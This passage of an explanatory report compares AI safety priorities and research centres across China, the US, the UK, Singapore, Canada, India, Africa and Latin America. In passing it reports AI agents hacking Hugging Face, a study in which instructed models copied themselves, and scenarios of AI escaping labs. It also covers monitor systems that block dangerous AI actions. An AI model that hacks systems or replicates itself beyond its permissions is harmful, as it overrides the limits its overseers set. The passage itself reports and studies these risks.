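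O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers with the British public, using a 2023 national survey. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three main harms. Opinions may have changed since, especially after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

### Chinese, American and British lists of risks

Official documents show what governments and companies want their experts to work on. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists discrimination, false content and effects on employment. It also lists assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control over AI, so the Chinese government, at least officially, shares the main worries of researchers in Berkeley.

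The closest American equivalent is the Generative AI Profile, published in 2024 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its twelve risks include weapons, cyberattacks, bias and false information, but loss of control is not listed as a separate risk. The two documents don't fit the expectation that American officials worry about loss of control and Chinese officials worry about everyday harm.

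The frameworks of individual laboratories are narrower in both countries. The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 concentrates on severe misuse and loss of control, as do most of the company frameworks that Silva and Oduro examined. A safety researcher at a frontier laboratory in Shanghai may therefore share more concerns about risk with a counterpart in San Francisco than with a Chinese official who deals with employment.

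Chinese rules also require chatbots to avoid content that might undermine the state. Checking whether a model criticises the government therefore officially counts as safety work in China, while many researchers elsewhere would call it censorship. This difference comes from the political system and is weak evidence of what Chinese people fear.

Official priorities within a country can also change much faster than the risks people there face. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July, the American government's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main risk framework.

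### Who should choose the tests

The language failures strongly support local testing, because a tester in London who speaks no Tigrinya cannot know that a sentence recommends insecticide. Sending every test to a laboratory in California would be slower and probably worse than paying doctors and linguists in Ethiopia to run the tests. Participants at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 made a commitment on multilingual evaluation, which Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* called "a massive step forward". The commitment's value will depend on which languages companies test and whether they publish the results.

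But loss of control is still a concern for every region. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco could attack a bank in Nairobi as easily as a bank in New York, so Kenyans have as much reason as Americans to want research on preventing such an escape.

They also do not prove that local testers should set the priorities for all research. A nurse who finds a deadly mistranslation knows something that experts in Berkeley do not, but she may have no view on whether the next million dollars should go to translation or to detecting deception in AI systems.

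Critics can answer that choosing a test already sets a priority. The institutes' joint exercise supports them. It covered ten languages and included Kenyan participants, but its five categories came from existing test sets, two of them American and one Japanese. The categories included intellectual property but not wrong medical advice. The 699 prompts, however well translated, were not designed to catch a sentence that told a patient to take insecticide. Local testers who only translate existing tests may never look for a danger that the original writers didn't think of.

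This is a good argument for letting local experts write some of the tests and choose some of the categories. It is a weaker argument for having them direct research on loss of control, because a lack of regional knowledge seldom holds that research back. How to divide money between that research and work on present harms is partly a question of values, which testing models cannot settle.

Better data could settle the factual part of the dispute. Institutes could test current models in perhaps 30 languages, using questions by native speakers about health, money and public services as well as crime and weapons. They would need to run each test several times and have local people judge the answers. Governments could also record serious incidents by country and language, along with the number of people using each system. Without that number, a country could look more dangerous simply because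 it had more users.

The rankings require a survey in which people divide a fixed budget between risks such as bad medical advice, job losses, surveillance and loss of control. A random sample of 400 people in each country would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. The survey should also include AI researchers, with enough of them in each country to allow a comparison.

Translating the survey would be hard. In *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety*, a translator preparing a flyer for schools in northern Nigeria describes getting stuck on the word "deepfakes". A phrase like "loss of control" could be even harder to translate, since people might take it to mean a faulty machine or a government that cannot regulate a company. The organisers would first have to ask a few dozen people what they thought each question meant.

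If Nigerians and Americans still divided the budget very differently after reading the same explanation of each risk, the critics would have good evidence that priorities set in California do not represent people elsewhere. If the two groups divided it similarly, the case for local testing would remain, but the claim that each region needs its own list of priorities would be much weaker.

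## Whether lasting centres of AI safety can be built in other countries

Testing models in 30 languages, or repeating a survey every year, takes local institutions that can keep their staff. Few institutions outside the USA and the UK do such work on AI safety in the narrow sense. People who defend the concentration of expertise in these two countries expect new centres to stay small, because the models, money and experienced colleagues are elsewhere. People who want experts in every region answer that Singapore and Montreal already have respected centres, and that groups in Nairobi and Buenos Aires are only a few years old.

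### How to judge a centre

A course can attract 1,000 people and still end when its organiser takes another job. Five measures give a better idea of whether a centre will last:

1. **Staff and money.** It has paid staff and several years of funding, preferably from more than one source.
2. **Research used abroad.** People outside the region cite its work, copy its methods or act on its results.
3. **Access to models.** It can test models before release or without their safeguards.
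4. **Influence on policy.** A government has changed a rule, a test or a budget because of its work.
5. **People who stay.** Those it trains can find jobs in the region.

Measures of success can conflict. A Kenyan graduate who joins GovAI in London counts as a success for the fellowship that trained her, but Nairobi has lost a researcher. A centre can also do a lot of good without becoming known abroad. If a small group in Addis Ababa persuaded hospitals to stop using a dangerous translation tool, it might prevent more harm than a group with many foreign citations.

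### China

China has enough researchers, money and models for lasting centres, and several already exist. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory founded in 2018, helped host a meeting in March 2024 where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. Concordia AI, a social enterprise (a business with a public purpose), advises Chinese companies on safety and connects them with researchers abroad.

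Some Chinese research has had a large foreign audience. In 2025 Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University won a best-paper award at ACL, the leading conference on language technology, for evidence that further training can easily undo a model's alignment. In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them suitable software, so the result does not show that the models would do so unprompted.

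The Chinese state also has early access to Chinese models, because companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Britain had to negotiate for such access. But the Chinese assessments are largely about forbidden content, and a foreign government learns little from them about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

China's limited standing abroad is due partly to political distrust and language, and probably also to how China has organised its safety work. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as the Chinese counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, is only a network of existing bodies. A Brazilian minister who wanted a Chinese body to test a new model would not know which member to ask. China is also outside the international network of safety institutes, so its researchers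 did not take part in the joint tests in ten languages, where government testers get to know each other's work.

China has lost many AI researchers to American organisations, but some have come back. Andrew Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and has trained many students there since. There seem to be no figures on where Chinese safety researchers end up, so it is unclear whether he is typical.

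### Singapore

Singapore, which has no frontier laboratory, made a university centre its national AI safety institute in 2024. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University had opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. The university is among the ten organisations with the most highly cited AI safety articles, so the institute's staff had strong colleagues from the start.

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore during the ICLR conference to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities including MIT, Stanford and Tsinghua, and several government institutes. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems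 after release. Its planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua.

The Consensus deals with research rather than regulation, which made agreement easier. Singapore also has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, so American and Chinese researchers could attend without appearing to side with the other country. Few other places could have hosted the meeting so easily. But only 11 countries were represented, and many of the leading participants already had authority in the field, so a sceptic could say that Singapore hosted the meeting while the expertise came from elsewhere.

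The joint language tests are stronger evidence against the sceptic's view than the Consensus is, because Singapore led the technical work. But the tests used models that anyone could download, so they do not show that Singapore's institute has special access to models.

Singapore's success weakens the claim that a centre needs a frontier laboratory nearby. But it is much weaker evidence of what Kenya could do, because Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and conducts most of its official business in English.

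### Canada

Montreal's authority in AI safety depends heavily on one scientist, Yoshua Bengio. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, and was already one of the world's most cited researchers when he turned to safety. Governments that asked him to chair the International AI Safety Report were relying on a reputation he had earned in other AI research.

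Public money had long supported that work. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a programme on neural networks, led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, when the approach was out of fashion. Bengio was a member. In 2017 the federal government set aside C$125 million for a national AI strategy, which supported institutes in three cities. One was Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, which now has more than 1,000 researchers and students, though most work on subjects other than safety.

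Bengio launched LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, in June 2025 with about $30 million and more than 15 researchers. It aims to build a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true. Such a system could check another AI's planned actions and block dangerous ones. LawZero's early donors included Jaan Tallinn and the American organisations Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. Canada's government also has a safety institute, which was announced in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

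A centre built around one person may not survive that person's departure. Mila has shown in part that it can, since Bengio gave up his post as scientific director in 2025 and Mila appointed Hugo Larochelle, formerly of Google, to succeed him. LawZero has not yet had to replace Bengio. Other countries also cannot copy the Canadian approach quickly, because more than 20 years passed between CIFAR's first grants for neural networks and the launch of LawZero.

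### India

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026. Rudra Chaudhuri, who works for an initiative linked to the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, wrote in the Hindustan Times around the end of September 2026 that the institute was still not operating. The plan is for a hub in the IT ministry with "spokes" in companies and research institutions across the country.

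According to Chaudhuri, no Indian body, public or private, exists solely to test the models that reach Indian users. Military officers keep asking him how they can know whether a model suits their needs. He argues that India takes part in most talks on AI standards but will have little influence without its own test results. His article is an opinion piece, and he wants the institute to open quickly, but the dates support his complaint about the delay.

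When the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it budgeted only about ₹20 crore (roughly $2.4 million) for "safe and trusted AI" out of a total of more than ₹10,000 crore (over $1.2 billion). By comparison, the British taskforce started with £100 million.

Chaudhuri compares the institute with the Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1948, and the Indian Space Research Organisation, founded in 1969. Both organisations are good evidence that India can build strong scientific institutions from very little. But famous scientists, Homi Bhabha and Vikram Sarabhai, led them, and both received public money for decades. The AI institute would need a similar commitment and would also have to persuade foreign companies to let it test their models.

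### Kenya and other parts of East Africa

The ILINA Program in Nairobi has introduced young Africans to research on catastrophic risk since 2022. In 2024 it offered a 12-week seminar, followed by about three months of project work, and paid each fellow $3,500. Subjects included AI, pandemics and animal welfare. A later appeal, Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, sought enough money to pay each fellow $12,000, closer to what similar fellowships elsewhere pay. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal.

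ILINA has reported that some alumni went on to the GovAI fellowship and the AI Futures Fellowship. In its appeal, it adds that others work at leading AI governance organisations, but it gives no numbers for either claim. A donor cannot tell whether these careers are typical without knowing how many people took part and where they all went.

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) defines a severe risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost a country 5% of its GDP. Five of its nine authors belong to ILINA. Kenya's economy produces roughly $120 billion a year, so damage of about $6 billion there would meet the paper's definition. OpenAI and Anthropic set their financial thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI disaster could therefore destroy a year of Kenya's output without reaching either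 company's financial threshold, though the companies' thresholds for deaths might still apply.

Such work can be fragile without paid staff. Volunteers at AI Safety East Africa, a newer group, taught 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* describes several promising projects by these learners that the group lacked the staff and money to continue.

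### South Africa

Cape Town has a larger cluster. AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit, ran a three-month fellowship there from January to April 2026 for research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped to pay for it. More than 1,000 people applied and ten took part. The participants came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

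The organisers of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship wanted to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs, and to help researchers who have trouble getting visas for those countries. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, including accommodation and a stipend of roughly $9,400. MATS pays nearly as much as that full cost in stipend alone. If the training in Cape Town is as good as in Berkeley, a funder could train two or three people there for the cost of one in Berkeley.

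It is hard to know so soon whether lasting centres can be built in other countries. None of the eight mentors the foundation named works at an African institution, so the fellowship still relied on experts elsewhere. AI Safety South Africa had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for its general costs and $134,000 from the UK institute for research on testing methods. The British grant suggests that a leading institute values the group's technical work, but neither sum would pay a research team for long.

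The Global Center on AI Governance, which led the African agenda for AI safety, works more on policy and human rights. Its *GCG Annual Report* (2026) lists a team of 13, more than 45 publications in a year and 97 independent sources that cited its research. The OECD and the governments of Australia and New Zealand are among those that have cited its index of responsible AI. Its research is used abroad more than that of many British and American groups of the same size. The report does not give the number of the Center's students who later found work in the field.

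The Global Center also runs the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry fund it. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* does not give the hub's budget. The university's *About the Hub* lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. The hub's published goals include training at least 20 researchers from seven countries and influencing policy in two, but none covers where the researchers should work afterwards.

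### A pan-African project based in Germany

The University of Bremen in Germany leads a research project on African AI governance that began on 1 April 2026 and is due to run until March 2030. The project held its first full meeting in Bremen in June 2026. ZeMKI's *New transdisciplinary project on AI governance in Africa (AI PAN-AFRICANISM)* (2026), an announcement by the university's media research centre, lists three partner organisations: the Media Foundation for West Africa and Nigeria's Media Rights Agenda, which campaign mainly for press freedom and digital rights, and the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network. A law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi will host one of three workshops.

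The German Volkswagen Foundation is paying €1,873,314 for the project, according to Media Rights Agenda's *University of Bremen Leads Collaboration with MRA, 2 Other CSOs*. That is about €470,000 a year, which gives the project more security than ILINA or AI Safety South Africa appears to have. The grant shows that funding can come from outside the USA and the UK. But the lead researcher and the new academic posts are at the University of Bremen, so much of the experience may stay there when the grant ends. Knowing how much of the money goes to the African partners would help to show whether the project is building centres in Africa or studying the continent from outside.

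### Latin America

Buenos Aires probably has the largest AI safety community in Latin America. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, based around the city's main public university, has a couple of hundred members and runs courses and a six-month mentored scholarship. Members have published on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is really doing, and on using debates between AI systems to help people supervise them. They do much of this work at weekend competitions and for workshops, without a permanent laboratory.

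Brazil has several small groups and some useful technical research. A team at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, which tests in English and Portuguese whether models can be made to produce attacks on minorities. Whether a model refused could depend heavily on which minority the request targeted. A tester in London could have used the same method, but would have needed Brazilians to write convincing Portuguese prompts.

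Other programmes have already closed, including Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded to bring students into the field, and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City. The Mexico City fellowship is probably the one that some of ILINA's alumni joined, so its closure would have removed an opportunity for Kenyans as well as Mexicans. No Latin American government has a working AI safety institute, although Brazil has announced one, and two Brazilian think tanks have proposed another.

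People in the region also disagree about whether catastrophic risk deserves so much attention. Some critics, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Others think Latin American countries could help prevent a catastrophe and should try. A possible compromise is to study how people could gradually lose control to AI. A similar worry is familiar in Latin America, where many economists have long argued that dependence on richer countries' technology and capital keeps the region poor.

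The dispute complicates funding for new centres. The main funding for work on catastrophic risk comes from the United States. Local universities may see a group that accepts it as a branch of a foreign movement, but the group may have no other way to pay its staff.

### Foreign money and the funder's agenda

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been the main funder of AI safety groups in Latin America, giving them roughly $800,000 in a handful of grants. That is little more than 1% of what it promised to Redwood Research alone. The FTX exchange's collapse in 2022 hurt this small field more than Berkeley's, because the region had few other donors to replace the lost money.

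Public funding is not necessarily more secure. Britain plans to cut its aid budget, which partly funds the African Hub, from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% in 2027. National science councils in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico fund AI research but have no clear programmes for safety. The UN's proposed fund still has no donors.

Funders can also influence what people study. Open Philanthropy gave $294,000 to Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa. The subjects ILINA offered in 2024, which included animal welfare and pandemics, closely match the priorities of effective altruists. A student more concerned about police surveillance might have felt out of place.

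ILINA's researchers could reply that they chose these questions because they consider them important. Abungu has argued in print that African governments should care about highly capable AI, and there is no reason to think he says so only for the money. In ILINA's paper on severe risks, Ireri and colleagues adapt the usual approach to African conditions, such as weak state services, armed conflict and poor internet connections, but they conclude that the continent is more likely to reveal faults common to all AI systems than to produce its own kinds of misalignment.

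IDRC describes its programme as a way for experts in developing countries to design and lead their own solutions. The Global Center's work supports this to some extent, since its research on online abuse of women and on South Africans' views of AI is far from what AI safety researchers in Berkeley usually study. The Center can still only do work that the Canadian and British governments will fund. A good test of a centre's independence would be whether its main funder renewed its grant after it published findings that embarrassed that funder.

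Coefficient Giving took a step towards other priorities in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* on global health and wellbeing offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how transformative AI could affect people's health and incomes, especially among the world's poor. Grants range from less than $100,000 for a short study to $10 million for a large new organisation. Suggested projects include finding out which jobs in poorer countries AI threatens, and helping governments there to redesign welfare payments before many people lose their jobs.

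People from any country could apply until 21 August, and Coefficient Giving especially wanted to start new organisations. That could help with one of the main shortages in Africa and Latin America. Grants normally last up to two years, though grants for founding an organisation are usually renewable. But none of the money is reserved for groups based in poorer countries, so a think tank in Washington could win a grant to study Kenya.

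The call also leaves catastrophic risk to another of Coefficient Giving's funds. A team in Nairobi that wanted to study loss of control would have to apply to that fund and compete with experienced groups in Berkeley. If African groups found it much easier to get money for welfare and health than for technical safety, they might become experts on how AI affects Africa while others kept authority over the most dangerous models. The upper figure of $30 million is only about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI work in 2026.

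### Emigration of trained researchers

Training programmes often count a job abroad as a success. The director of AI Safety South Africa says he has supported at least ten people in major career decisions, including an engineer at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellow. Neither organisation is based in Africa. Latin Americans also study catastrophic risk at British and American institutions. Renan Araújo, a Brazilian, works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Clarissa Rios Rojas, a Peruvian, works at Cambridge.

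Emigrating is often the sensible choice. A graduate in Santiago who wants a permanent job in technical safety will find hardly any at home, and some Latin Americans in the field say that the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union. More training without more jobs could therefore increase emigration.

People who leave may still help. Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, and can introduce Kenyan fellows to British researchers. Four of the ILINA researchers on the severe-risk paper also belong to the African Hub in Cape Town, so some experience is moving between African centres. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship say that South African universities increasingly want safety researchers. If they are right, more graduates will be able to stay, provided the universities create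 permanent posts.

### Computing power

The Cape Town fellowship planned to spend 2% of its budget on computing, or about $410 per fellow, compared with $24,000 at MATS. Lambda, an American cloud company, donated computing power, so fellows had more than the budget covered. But a centre that relies on such donations cannot easily plan a three-year experiment.

The shortage affects some kinds of research much more than others. A team can test a released model in Kiswahili over an ordinary internet connection, paying a company a small amount for each answer, but studying the inner workings of a large open model requires expensive chips for weeks or months. Ireri and colleagues recommend free software, sharing methods and results, and testing in tiers, which usually means running cheap checks on everything and expensive ones only where the cheap ones find a problem.

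The African Hub is also trying to get more chips. University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* describes an African Compute Initiative that would let researchers study safety and develop local tools, but does not give the planned capacity. Even a generous supply of chips would not give researchers access to unreleased models, which only the developers or a government with power over them can grant.

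### What the stronger centres share

The table gives a rough judgement of each place on the five measures. "No figures" means the place's centres have not published enough to judge.

| Place | Secure funding | Research used abroad | Special access to models | Influence on policy | People who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | Strong | Chinese models | Strong at home, limited abroad | Mixed |
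| Singapore | Strong | Strong | Unclear | Strong | No figures |
| Canada | Strong | Strong | Unclear | Strong | No figures |
| India's new institute | Uncertain | Too early | None so far | Too early | Too early |
| Kenya and South Africa | Weak | Moderate | None known | Moderate | No figures |
| Latin America | Weak | Limited | None known | Limited | No figures |

China, Singapore and Canada all had strong universities in related subjects and years of public funding before they set up AI safety bodies. Those universities offered permanent jobs, so researchers could stay when a grant ended. Canada also had a scientist whom foreigners trusted, and Singapore offered them a neutral place to meet. Britain had similar advantages in 2023, along with DeepMind.

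A frontier laboratory is less clearly necessary. Neither Singapore nor Montreal had one, and China's laboratories have not given its researchers much standing abroad. But Britain still has far more access to unreleased models than Singapore or Canada appears to have. A country without a leading laboratory can probably build a good research centre, but may struggle to build one that governments consult when a dangerous new model appears.

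These comparisons are weak evidence about causes, because there are only a few successful countries and they are also richer or much larger than Kenya. Some countries, possibly including Germany, may have had good universities and public money and still failed to build a safety centre.

Better records would help to show whether centres last. Each centre could publish its budget, the share from its largest funder and the number of staff with contracts longer than two years. Fellowships could report where every participant works one, three and five years later, including those who left the field. The Cape Town organisers could follow the 30 rejected applicants who came closest to being accepted. If the fellows were no more likely than these applicants to be working on AI safety three years later, the fellowship would mainly be selecting people who would have succeeded anyway. With only ten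 fellows a year, this comparison would need several cohorts.

Funders could learn even more by giving a few existing groups five years of secure funding. Suppose ILINA and the Buenos Aires hub could each use it to offer ten permanent research jobs at good local salaries. If most of the people they hired stayed and other countries used their work, the shortage of jobs would have been the main obstacle. If the best researchers still left for London and San Francisco, money alone would not be enough, and access to models and experienced colleagues would look more important. India may provide a similar test once its institute opens. It has a much larger pool of researchers, and its government could fund the institute without foreign donors.
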